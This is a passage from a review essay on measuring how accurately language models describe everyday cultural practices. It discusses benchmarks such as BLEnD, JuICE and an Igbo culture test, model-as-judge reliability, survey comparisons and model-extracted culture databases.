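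1. The model answers an open question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday in their own country. Researchers record the activations for the nouns and verbs in its answer and add them together, separately for each layer, or stage of processing.
2. They give the same model an "inspection prompt", a list of associated words that ends in a placeholder, "x". They replace the activations at "x" with the recorded ones and let the model continue the list.
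3. They compare each word it produces with the original question and keep those that are more similar in meaning than average.

In the Greek example, the model answered "Zakynthos", and the decoded words included Crete, Rhodes, Turkey and Istanbul. To measure how much two cultures overlap in such lists, Yu and colleagues first calculate how distinctive each item is. For item $k$ and culture $y$,

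$$\chi_{k,y} = \frac{\big(\max(0,\; g_{k,y} - E_{k,y})\big)^2}{E_{k,y}},$$

where $g_{k,y}$ is how often the item appeared for that culture and $E_{k,y}$ is how often it would appear if it had no special link to any culture. The "flattening score" from culture A to culture B adds up the distinctiveness for A of every item that is also distinctive for B. The score isn't symmetrical. In Llama 3.1, it was high from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan.

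Scores were low for Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and Assam when these were the cultures under comparison. This isn't a good result, because the score is a sum and a culture with few decoded items gets a low total. Yu and colleagues think the models held less knowledge about these places.

They checked the method in two ways. When they replaced the real activations with random noise, the decoded words were less than half as similar to the question. When they added the decoded words to the original BLEnD questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 48% to 55%, and the other two models also improved. On a second set of questions, which asked models to find names in a text, the words didn't help consistently, and Llama did worse.

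The decoded words seem to carry real information, but they are a list of associations. "Olive oil" in the list for Andalusia would show that the model connects the two, but not that it represents the everyday habit of putting olive oil on toast. The words are still generated text and may depend on the inspection prompt. The method needs access to a model's activations, and Yu and colleagues tried it only on three small models, so we can't yet learn much from it about the best current models.

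### Free writing, and who judges it

Most people who ask a model about a culture want a written answer, not a multiple-choice one. Hiring people from each culture to score written answers is slow and expensive, so many researchers use another language model as the judge. Two studies from 2026 tested how well this works.

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, wrote 296 questions about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria with help from native speakers. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Every question has a multiple-choice version and a version that requests a two-to-four-sentence explanation. The wrong options reflect particular misunderstandings, such as a Western assumption, a Yoruba or Hausa custom, or a generalisation about all of Africa.

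Uzor and colleagues tested eight models in three conditions: entirely in English, with an Igbo question and English instructions, and entirely in Igbo. For 59 of the questions, a linguist who is a native Igbo speaker scored 1,415 explanations from 0 to 2 on accuracy, richness, language and appropriateness to the situation. On these questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight, chose the right option 97.2% of the time, and 26.0% of its explanations were fully accurate. No other model gave a fully accurate explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

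The answer options probably explain much of this gap. For a proverb about sharing with the extended family first, one wrong option says that resources "must be strictly divided into equal individual portions" to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A reader who had never heard an Igbo proverb could probably rule that out. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered 96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in English, but its explanations were almost never accurate. For four of the eight models, accuracy also fell significantly when the options were reordered, which shouldn't happen if a model is answering from stored knowledge.

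For most models, accuracy and richness were about as poor in English as in Igbo, so a weak command of Igbo can't be the main reason for the low scores. Only Gemini's accuracy improved, from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when everything was in Igbo. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored the other seven models' explanations, and Uzor and colleagues compared its scores with the linguist's.

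| Quality (0 to 2) | Linguist's average | Gemini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Richness | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Language | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Appropriateness | 0.77 | 1.56 |

The two agreed closely about language but hardly at all about accuracy. Gemini probably couldn't detect many of the errors, since only about a quarter of its own explanations were fully accurate.

However, only one linguist did the human scoring, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from their strictness. The instructions told raters to choose the lower score when in doubt. Judging by the averages, the linguist gave 170 of GPT-4o mini's 177 explanations zero for accuracy, which is very harsh. The linguist also gave every explanation identical scores for accuracy and richness. Uzor and colleagues argue that a wrong answer can't be rich, but the linguist may not have treated the two as separate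 qualities. A second human rater would help a lot. The gap between formats doesn't depend on the linguist, though, because even Gemini's more generous scores average less than a third of the available points for accuracy.

*JuICE* (2026) is larger and involves more human judges. Three models wrote 1,050 stories, sets of ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native annotators, from a pool of 44, and two language models marked passages with cultural or linguistic errors in each text. An error stayed in the collection only if the people who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

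A "thin" error, such as a false fact or a grammatical mistake, is one that someone could look up or spot on the surface. Noticing a "thick" error requires a feel for how things in a culture fit together. In one story set in Indonesia, the city smells pleasantly of jasmine, a scent that Indonesian readers associate with funerals and ceremonies. In another, a character in Bangladesh goes to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

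Ten main models then tried to find the errors. A find counted if the passage it marked overlapped sufficiently with the annotated one. The overall score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ (precision) is the share of a model's finds that were annotated errors and $R$ (recall) is the share of annotated errors that it found. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.51, and GPT-5.5 was just behind. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44, since it was right more often than either but missed nearly two thirds of the errors. Among errors that human annotators had found, no model caught more than 48%. The six best models did worst when something essential was missing from the text, and caught only 19% to 31% of such errors.

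Explaining the types of error and giving examples helped slightly. Gemma 4 31B then found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but also raised more false alarms. Checking claims against reference sources works for ordinary facts but did badly here, scoring 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. Few web pages state what people in a culture don't do, for example that Korean bakeries don't put black garlic in chocolate truffles.

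These scores may be somewhat too pessimistic. The collection doesn't contain every error, so a judge loses points when it finds a real one that nobody marked. The annotators came largely from universities, and people from other backgrounds might object to different things. The tested models were the best of spring 2026, not those of December. Even so, the results call for caution about any study in which a model does all the marking. In the last part of *ScopeBench*, for instance, GPT-5.5 wrote false statements about norms and also judged how other models responded to them. By its count, the six models that were best at labelling norms still accepted or mishandled 40% to 42% of the statements. That may be about right, but the exact figure isn't reliable without human checks.

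### The trivia critique and the reply to it

Some researchers think the problem goes deeper than format or marking. Zhou and colleagues object to treating culture as a list of facts of the form "in group X, people do Y". They argue that collecting such statements from online discussions mainly shows what the writers believe about the group. For example, people in the American Midwest say "pop" for fizzy drinks, but Americans also like to repeat this about Midwesterners, and could go on repeating it after Midwesterners had stopped saying it. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) lists six faults in existing tests, including assuming that members of a culture agree and removing context from the situations in the questions.

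Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India about AI-generated images of their own cultures. Participants cared about accuracy, such as whether Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower had the right shape. They also cared about what was missing, whether details belonged to their own region, whether the parts fitted together, and what an image implied. One Pakistani participant objected to an image of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest. The error types in *JuICE* adapt these categories to text.

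The discussions revealed differences between participants that a quiz with one correct answer per question would miss. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz, with contests in which people knock eggs together. Another described music and sports, and a third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi.

Qadri and colleagues accept that thin tests suit matters of fact and that their own method is slow and hard to scale. They don't claim that their findings apply elsewhere. It would be impractical to hold workshops in fifty countries every time a company releases a model, but a researcher can put the same 500 narrow questions to last year's model and this year's, or to models from two companies, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test.

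Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, try to keep that advantage without reducing culture to quiz questions. Qadri is one of them, so the two camps' views aren't far apart. They recommend defining the ability before choosing many separate measurements for it. These include whether a model notices that a question depends on culture, works out which culture it concerns, and gives answers that are accurate, varied and appropriate. Uzor and colleagues took three of their four scores from this framework. It makes it harder to present a multiple-choice score as "cultural understanding", though it doesn't guarantee that any single measurement is good.

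Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers test a model for a particular use and audience, such as a recipe app that offers local substitutes for ingredients, rather than for general "cultural competence". That makes sense for products, but it wouldn't establish whether a model's statements about Andalusia are true.

For measuring how well a model's knowledge matches what people do, narrow tests seem more useful than their critics allow, provided that they specify a group and an occasion and keep the spread of answers. Thick evaluation partly measures how people want others to see them. Participants in Pakistan all knew that their streets had electricity poles, but they disagreed about whether images should include the poles because they differed over how they wanted to be seen. Still, people who know a place are much better than outsiders at working out what to ask. Participants in an Andalusian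 workshop might point out that many people have coffee at home at seven and toast in a bar at eleven. "The usual breakfast" would then be two meals, and a survey should ask about both before anyone tests a model on either.

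## How accurate models are about everyday life in particular places

Premise 3 requires a model's answers to be true of the people they describe. Most of the evidence comes from quizzes with short, checkable answers, and in early tests accuracy varied widely by country. Shen and colleagues gave eight models the GeoMLAMA questions as multiple choice. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85% correctly for China and 81% for both the United States and India, but only 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran. Random guessing would have scored about 25%. Asking in Persian raised the score for Iran to 51%, while asking in Swahili lowered Kenya's to 45%.

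Shen and colleagues think the models had learned from less text about Iran and Kenya. That is probably part of the reason, but Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, beat GPT-4 on both countries, scoring 53% for Iran and 62% for Kenya. The marking may have helped Vicuna-13B, because a reply passed if a correct answer appeared anywhere in it, so a wordy model had more chances to be right.

They also asked the models where statements that are true everywhere, such as "Accidents can happen to anyone", were most likely to be true. The models had to choose one of the five countries, and they chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. Since no country is a better answer than the others, the choices show which country these models treated as the default.

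### BLEnD and its extension

GeoMLAMA's 16 topics cover little of an ordinary day. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers habits that sources like Wikipedia leave out, such as what people eat on their birthdays and which sports children play at school. Native speakers wrote its questions about food, sport, work, family, education, and holidays and leisure. One question is when people in a given place typically have dinner, to be answered with a time such as 20:00. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* extended the collection from 16 language-place pairs to 33, including Basque in the Basque Country and Tamil in Sri Lanka.

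At least five native speakers answered the questions for each pair. For the newer sets, they had to have spent at least half their lives in the region. They worked without search engines or language models and could give up to three answers per question, or say that they didn't know or that the question didn't apply. The organisers then merged trivial variants such as "apple" and "apples", but kept "fruit" and "mango" separate.

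A program marked each of the model's short answers by removing differences such as accents and word endings, then looking for an exact match in the resulting list. The organisers deliberately avoided a looser comparison of meanings because, for example, "a croissant" and "bread" are similar answers to a question about breakfast, but one may be right and the other wrong.

GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, served as a baseline and was given only simple instructions. On the newer sets it averaged 59.5% for short answers, with scores ranging from 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic to 85.2% for Singapore in English. The table gives its results for seven of the places.

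| Place and local language | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Ecuador (Spanish) | 53.2% | 61.2% | 99.2% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
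| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |

The multiple-choice average was 92.7%, and the best competing system reached 94.8%. These scores are high mostly because the wrong options come from other countries. For Morocco, GPT-4.1 got 84.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. Assuming it guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 80% of them, yet it got only 43.4% right when it had to produce its own answers in English. The models in the Igbo study similarly chose the right options but explained them badly.

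### What exact matching and five informants do to the scores

Exact matching lowers the scores, more in some languages than in others. When one competing team had people mark its system's Persian answers by hand, the score was 18 percentage points higher than the one the program gave. Arabic words can also have many valid forms, so GPT-4.1's answers about Morocco may be considerably more accurate than its score of 31.2% suggests. If the five informants wrote 21:00 and 21:30 for dinner, a model that answered 21:15 would presumably get no credit.

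Using five informants can make a model look better than it is. In *BLEnD*, a short answer counts as correct if any annotator gave it. Suppose that each informant names one practice, their own. The chance that at least one of five names a practice with prevalence $q$ is then

$$1-(1-q)^5.$$

If five informants are chosen at random, the chance that at least one follows a given habit is 41% when one person in ten follows it, and 67% when one in five does. A model that gets credit for matching any informant's answer could therefore gain many marks for describing minority habits as what people "usually" do. The real chances are probably higher, because informants could give up to three answers.

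The informants' votes can't show how common a practice is either. On average, the most popular answer in *BLEnD* got 3.16 of the five votes. If three of five randomly chosen people name an answer, the share of the population that would name it could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The informants weren't randomly chosen, however. Some groups of five came from a single locality, and the organisers of the extension recruited informants for Japan, France and Australia through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

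The two errors shift scores in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either for most of the languages, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact order of the places. But marking errors can't easily explain the whole spread in scores, because much of it remains when every answer is in English. On the original sets, GPT-4.1 scored 80.2% for the United States and 42.2% for Ethiopia in English.

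The questions are also a problem because, for the newer sets, the organisers translated or adapted existing ones, for example by replacing "the U.S." with "Australia" in a question about schoolchildren's snacks. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* argues that moving a question and its answer to another country distorts them. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* reduces this distortion by collecting new answers and letting people say that a question doesn't apply, as a Bulgarian might about the Mid-Autumn Festival. But a Bulgarian test adapted from other people's questions still omits topics that only a Bulgarian would have thought to ask about.

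### Do newer models do better?

The winning short-answer system used GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-4.1, and searched a collection of cultural documents before it answered. It averaged 59.5%, the same as the baseline, but scored 17 points higher for Ecuador in Spanish, 10 higher for Basque and 14 lower for Tamil in Singapore. The marking may also limit how much a better model can score, because the program rejects some correct answers.

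On the original 2024 sets, the same system scored 100% for China and 97.8% for Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4.1 had scored 35.4% on the Ethiopian set. The organisers suspect that some newer models had already trained on the published answers. The answers may also have been in the documents that the system searched. Either way, near-perfect scores on those sets are no longer evidence of knowledge about Ethiopia, so the organisers' main results cover only the new sets.

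There don't seem to be published *BLEnD* scores for the strongest models of late 2026, but results on a different test suggest that the older results are out of date. *PUMA* (2026) asks questions about Polish images and documents. On images of contemporary life, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36 and Claude Fable 5, from later the same year, scored 62. Contemporary life was still Fable 5's weakest subject among the image questions, behind history and culture (76) and geography and the environment (85). The gap was wider for Opus 4.7, which scored 62 on each of the other two subjects.

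This fits the idea that models learn about named and documented things more easily than about daily habits. But a model can also fail an image question because it misreads the picture, and Poland has far more text online than Ethiopia. GPT-4.1's 59.5% is not a reliable estimate of what current models know, and Fable 5's gains may not extend to Morocco.

### Whose practice a national answer describes

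*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about "India" have a single Indian answer. The study put 611 questions to 25 people, five from each of five regions. The questions covered eight areas of life, including food, festivals and traffic. A region had an agreed answer if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent replies. For 96 questions, no region had an agreed answer, which left 515 questions and 1,630 regional answers.

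For 132 questions, each of the five regions had an agreed answer, and all five gave the same answer to 52 of these (39.4%). When asked about harvest festival games, for example, southern participants named jallikattu, a contest with bulls, and central participants named flying kites. When asked when shops offer discounts, northern, western and central participants named the festival of Diwali, while eastern participants named Durga Puja.

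Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense in India is regional, not national, but the data support a weaker version of this claim. Any two regions agreed on 60.1% to 68.3% of the questions that both could answer, and agreement among five regions is much harder to reach than agreement between two. The comparison was also strict. It treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers about festive clothes, and the northern answer "jewellery" and the southern answer "bangles" as different answers about gifts for new parents.

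The regions are huge. South India includes speakers of Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Telugu. Participants from the east agreed on only 53.6% of the 515 questions. All the participants came from Prolific, which probably over-represents people who speak English and spend time online, so a study with villagers might find more variation.

Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then answered the 1,630 questions with the region named, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Gemini 3 Flash also marked the answers. Two people checked 200 of its marks and agreed with 87% to 88% of them.

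Only 13.4% to 20.9% of the models' answers were fully correct, while 61.3% to 75.3% were partly correct and 10.6% to 17.8% were wrong. With half a mark for each partly correct answer, overall accuracy was 49.5% to 52.6% and barely changed from region to region.

Most of the partly correct answers seem to have lost marks for saying too much. In a sample of 100 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 included unnecessary material, one left something out and ten did both. For instance, when asked which colours people in West India avoid, the agreed answer was black on auspicious holidays, but models added new-moon days, mourning and particular weekdays. Madhusudan and colleagues suspect that models elaborate on a generic template of Indian culture instead of recalling anything about the region.

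That may be right, but the marking can't separate it from a habit of giving long answers. Some of the additions could be true of West India even though the five participants didn't mention them. A limit of five words per answer would have made the test more informative. The "fully correct" score probably understates what the models know, but it may be a fair measure of how well they would serve as a record, because a reader can't tell the regional custom from the padding around it.

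In a second test, the models answered 79 multiple-choice questions about India with no region named. Each option was an answer that people from one or more regions agreed on. An unbiased model would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. The models chose Central India's 24.7% to 28.8% of the time and North India's 22.4% to 26.1%, and most of the corresponding shortfall was in answers from the west and east. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute this to the amount of Hindi text online and the influence of Hindi-language media, though they didn't test either explanation.

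An equal split isn't the right answer to a question about India, however. The regions have different populations, and a model that always picked the most common practice in the country wouldn't choose them equally often. To decide whether the models are biased or roughly right, we would need to know how many Indians follow each practice, and 25 people can't supply that. (The way models portray India in stories is a separate problem, which comes up in "Knowledge a model holds but does not show".)

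### When everyone in a group gets the same answer

Dividing a country into regions doesn't solve the problem, because people in the same town also differ. Researchers call it flattening when a model makes the members of a group look more alike than they are. (Compression is the same error between societies.) The obvious remedy is to describe a person in more detail, by age, sex, income and so on, and ask the model what that person would do.

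*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) illustrates the limits of this remedy with a panel survey of opinions and an American survey of health and diet. With some real responses for calibration, simulated answers can give unbiased estimates for a population. But the model can't distinguish between two people with the same demographic profile, because it has no information about their food allergies or childhood diets, which strongly affect what they eat.

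The invented survey of Andalusian breakfasts, in which 45% of adults have toast and 20% have only coffee, shows how this leads to flattening. If a researcher asks a model about 100 people with the same profile and it always gives the most likely breakfast, all 100 will have toast and none will have only coffee. If the model instead chooses at random according to its own probabilities, the variety returns, but the shares will be right only if those probabilities match the real prevalence. Researchers can test whether they do.

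### Comparisons with surveys and records of behaviour

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested models against ten large American datasets, including surveys of diet, exercise, drug use and household spending, and official figures on arrests, degrees and occupations. Some of the data, for example on drug use, are still self-reported, but the surveys are nationally representative, which makes them a much better basis for comparison than five informants.

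They questioned the models in two ways. In the first, they asked something like "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". If "yes" got 0.01 and "no" got 0.03, the implied prevalence was 25%. In the second, they asked for the probability directly, and the model chose a band such as 0–5%.

The score compares the model's error with that of an uninformed guess:

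$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{guess}}},\; 0\right).$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the survey's figures, averaged over the groups in the question. The guess gives every answer an equal share. For yes-or-no questions, it instead assumes that everyone does what the majority does if that is closer to the survey's figures. If the survey's figure is 30%, a guess of 50% is off by 20 points. A model's estimate of 40% is off by 10 points and scores 50.

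On questions that specified one characteristic, such as age, the best average score was 22 out of 100 with the first method, simulating people one at a time, and 41 with the second, asking the model for a share. On questions that combined two to five characteristics, the best averages fell to 17 and 33. The second method's much higher scores are a point against simulating people one at a time. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the strongest models in the study, beat the open models on a subset of the harder questions. But giving the national average for every group would have scored 46 on that subset, and no model did meaningfully better.

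The scoring is harsh when the truth is close to an even split. If the true figure is 48%, a model that estimates 45% scores zero because a guess of 50% would have been closer, even though a user might be quite happy with 45%. Harsh scoring is a weaker explanation for the comparison with the national average, because both were scored the same way. That comparison suggests that these models had little useful knowledge of how behaviour varies between groups such as young and old Americans.

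The models did best on arrests, the census, degrees and occupations, and less well on the surveys closest to daily life, which cover health, diet, drug use and spending. Searching the web didn't help much. On 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored zero, it still scored zero with web access. All of these results are for the United States, which probably has more text about it than any other country. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

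*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a coarser question. The researchers asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often does each of 12 jobs and 10 household activities in their country, with answers ranging from "almost always men" to "almost always women". *BLEnD*'s instructions had used almost the same question, about who does the chores, as an example of a stereotypical question to avoid. When the researchers asked five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1, the models' answers correlated strongly with the survey's, at 0.81 on average.

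The survey measures what people believe about their country, and those beliefs may be inaccurate. For the United States, its results for the 12 jobs correlated at 0.95 with official employment statistics. For India, the correlation was only 0.42 overall but 0.89 for five formal jobs, such as doctor and teacher. The disagreement was mostly about informal work. Kazemi and colleagues point out that official surveys undercount women in such work, so the respondents may be closer to the truth than the statistics.

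Kazemi and colleagues checked the survey against official statistics, not the models. If a model has a correlation of $r_1$ with the survey and the survey has one of $r_2$ with the statistics, the correlation between the model and the statistics must lie in the range

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

If the average of 0.81 held for the 12 jobs in each country, the models' correlation with the statistics would have to be at least 0.59 for the United States. For India, it could be anything from −0.19 to 0.87, so we would know almost nothing about the models' accuracy there. Even a high correlation wouldn't mean that the levels were right, because a model could put the jobs in the correct order and still exaggerate how male or female each one is.

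Time-use diaries come closer to recording behaviour, and a few projects have started to use them. *CityReal* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to simulate 3,000 residents of the Tokyo area for two months, and compared their time use with Japan's 2021 time-use survey. The simulation closely matched the survey's shares for work, commuting, housework, and sleep and personal care in each age group. However, it includes a stage that adjusts the residents towards population statistics. The match therefore shows that researchers can tune a simulation to fit a known result, but doesn't show that the model knew how people in Tokyo spend their days.

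*XChoice* (2026) uses diaries from 4,307 Americans, who spent an average of 247 minutes a day on work and 578 on sleep and personal care. It compares the trade-offs behind people's use of time with those behind a model's choices. This can help explain why a model's decisions differ from people's, but it does not involve asking the model what Americans do.

The most direct record comes from a single office, where Cheng, Yang and colleagues filmed four rooms for a working week and labelled activities such as using a computer, talking or having a meal (*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, 2026). They then had a language model simulate the working days of the five people who appeared most often. The six versions they tried differed in how much information the model received about each person's real behaviour.

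Simulations given statistics on how often people switched activities and what they did at each time of day came closest to the real distribution of activities. But they broke the day into too many short pieces and made each person's days too similar. Agreement for the group as a whole could also hide errors about individuals, such as when a simulation has the right total number of coffee breaks but gives them to the wrong people. Five people in one office can't tell us anything about a culture, but the study does show a loss of variation that averages would miss.

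A direct test of the strong claim would be to ask a model, with no calibration, what share of people do something, and compare its answer with a record it hadn't seen. INE's time-use diaries would suit this well if the figures were too new to be in the training text. Registers of births and marriages would also work, because they don't depend on anyone's memory of what is usual. Such a test will be harder to run where a model might seem most useful as a substitute for records. Kazemi and colleagues had no comparable official statistics for Kenya or Nigeria, even on which jobs men and women do.

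## Extracting a written record of culture from a model

In most tests so far, researchers chose the questions and the model answered them. To produce a written record of a culture, a model also has to choose what is worth recording. Researchers first built databases of customs from web pages and Wikipedia, where readers could look for the source of an entry. Later they began to extract entries from models, which is quick and covers more cultures but leaves no source to check.

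### From web pages to model output

In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022) built a database called CANDLE from a large collection of English web pages. To find statements about food in 196 countries, they started with about eight billion sentences and kept the 300 million that mentioned a country. They then kept general statements, such as "Germans like their currywurst", and removed personal remarks and one-off events, such as "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". A classifier picked out 769,000 sentences about food, and a program grouped those with similar meanings. The full database also covers drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions and contains 1.1 million sentences in about 60,000 groups.

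CANDLE's ranking favours statements that set a country apart. For each group of sentences $c$, it calculates

$$D(c) = \log \frac{\sum_{c'} n_{c'}}{\sum_{c' \sim c} n_{c'}},$$

where $n_{c'}$ is the number of sentences in group $c'$. The upper sum covers every group on the same subject, for all countries, and the lower one covers only the groups that make a similar statement to $c$. Statements that people write about many countries therefore score low, however true they are. The final ranking averages this score with three others, one of which is how often the statement appears.

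Nguyen and colleagues also asked GPT-3, an early large model, for short sentences on the same subjects. Crowdworkers rated GPT-3's sentences about as plausible as CANDLE's (1.26 and 1.25 out of 2) but less distinctive (0.73 against 0.89). For example, GPT-3 wrote that people in China wear coats and scarves in winter. When the countries' names were removed, GPT-3 guessed the right country 75% of the time from CANDLE's statements but only 58% of the time from its own.

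In *No Culture Left Behind*, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built the CultureAtlas database from Wikipedia. They began with each country's pages on topics such as holidays and dining etiquette, followed links up to two steps away, and added translated pages from the country's main language. A language model then selected 127,000 sentences about general customs from 41,000 pages. The database covers 2,557 ethnic and language groups, so it can record differences within a country. At Chinese New Year, for example, people in Beijing give red envelopes with a lot of money to a few close relatives, while people in Guangdong give small amounts to many acquaintances. Five judges approved 93% of a small sample, but they came from communities in only a few countries, so we know little about how accurate the entries are for most groups.

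Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, built a database called Mango without using source pages. They asked GPT-3.5 for statements about a concept, such as chopsticks, or a culture, such as Japan. When a reply mentioned a new concept or culture, they used it in another prompt. After filtering, they had 507,780 statements, which they sorted by meaning into 167,396 groups. GPT-3.5 then summarised each group in a sentence. For example, it condensed several statements about tipping in Japan into the statement that tipping is uncommon there and may seem rude. The whole process cost $112 and could run in under five hours.

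CANDLE counts the web sentences that make each statement, and the web collection behind it includes the address of every page. Mango counts how many times GPT-3.5 generated each statement, so the tipping entry's count of nine doesn't measure how many people in Japan leave tips. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes it impossible to trace a statement to its source, and that they can't tell whether GPT-3.5's training text has systematic gaps because they don't know what that text was.

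Mango's prompts may also have exaggerated differences between cultures. Each included five examples that contrasted cultures, such as cars being important in the United States but a luxury in poorer countries. The database covers about 11,000 cultures unevenly, with 9,097 statements about the United States and 143 about "Amazonian tribes", which it treats as a single culture.

Crowdworkers rated Mango slightly above CANDLE on whether its statements reflected real cultural knowledge (1.53 out of 2 against 1.42). But they often disagreed with each other: their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About a fifth said they were unfamiliar with the cultures they were judging, and workers were told to look for information online. A popular misconception could pass this kind of check, as it could with CultureBank, the database built from social media posts.

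### Chains of everyday actions

A custom like not tipping fits into one sentence, but a wedding is a sequence of events, so Tonga and colleagues extracted chains of actions instead of isolated facts. Each link is a triple, consisting of two actions and the relation between them. They used five relations, three of them from ATOMIC, an earlier database of everyday events. In the table, "x" is the person who acts and "o" stands for others.

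| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xNext | What x will probably want to do next | Buys groceries → wants to cook |
| xEffect | How the action affects x | Gives a gift → gets thanked |
| xNeed | What x has to do first | Cooks a meal → must gather ingredients |
| oNext | What others will probably want to do next | Calls the police → they want to send officers |
| oEffect | How the action affects others | Insults someone → that person feels angry |

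Tonga and colleagues chose China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, and 65 subtopics, including breakfast, punctuality, wedding dowries and inheritance. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because native speakers had preferred its first results for China and Indonesia to those of Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the process in English for all five countries, and also in Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese for the countries where those languages are spoken.

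One of their own examples is breakfast in Indonesia. The actions below are invented, but the steps follow their procedure.

1. *Initial generation.* A prompt asks GPT-4o for as many if-then statements as possible about breakfast in Indonesia. One of them is "If someone hears the porridge seller's cart, then they will want to buy bubur ayam", which is rice porridge with chicken. The relation is xNext.
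2. *Intermediate steps.* GPT-4o breaks this statement into smaller ones. The person hears the cart and takes a bowl outside (xNext), the seller asks which toppings they want (oNext), and the person buys the porridge (xNext).
3. *Later steps.* GPT-4o continues from the purchase. The person wants to eat before leaving for work (xNext), and a neighbour wants to order too (oNext).
4. *Merging.* A program compares each of these later actions with those already in the database. If a new action is "purchases chicken porridge" and its similarity to "buys bubur ayam" is above 0.8, the program uses the existing wording. Two chains can then meet at the same action.
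5. *Repetition.* The expansion runs for three rounds. It continues only from xNext and oNext statements, and keeps at most six statements per action for the next round.

The procedure has two obvious risks. In the second step, GPT-4o has to connect a given beginning to a given end, so it will probably write plausible intermediate steps even if it has learned nothing about them. Merging could also remove real differences, because "serves the oldest guest first" and "serves the youngest guest first" are similar sentences that describe opposite customs.

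For the four countries with two versions, Tonga and colleagues ended up with 28,670 statements in English and 16,709 in the local languages. The English chains were also longer. Those about Japan averaged roughly 18 steps in English and four in Japanese.

### What the annotators' scores mean

Two native annotators per country judged a sample of 50 chains in each version, along with the individual statements in them. All ten annotators had degrees and had lived in the country for at least ten years. They answered yes or no to three questions:

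- *Correctness:* are both actions valid, and does the relation describe the link between them accurately?
- *Cultural specificity* (which Tonga and colleagues call "cultural relevance"): is the statement particular to the country, as opposed to universal or common to many cultures?
- *Coherence:* does the whole chain make sense, with no contradictions?

The table shows the average percentage of "yes" answers.

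| Country | Language | Specific to the country | Correct | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 40.0% | 96.6% | 82.9% |
| China | English | 80.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% |
| China | Chinese | 59.1% | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| Egypt | English | 56.9% | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 13.4% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| Japan | English | 72.7% | 88.3% | 42.9% |
| Japan | Japanese | 55.9% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
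| Indonesia | English | 40.0% | 81.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 42.1% | 70.7% | 73.9% |

Nearly all the statements about England were correct, but most weren't specific to it. For instance, "If someone buys groceries, they will want to cook" would be just as correct for Japan.

For Egypt, 56.9% of the statements were specific in English and only 13.4% in Arabic. The same two people judged both versions, so a difference between annotators can't explain the gap. (The section "Knowledge a model holds but does not show" covers possible reasons why English often does better.) A statement that isn't specific can still be true. A custom that Egyptians share with Jordanians might fail the specificity test and still be an important part of life in Egypt.

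A useful entry would be both correct and specific, but the table reports the two separately. If a share $s$ of judgments are "specific" and a share $c$ are "correct", the share that are both must lie between

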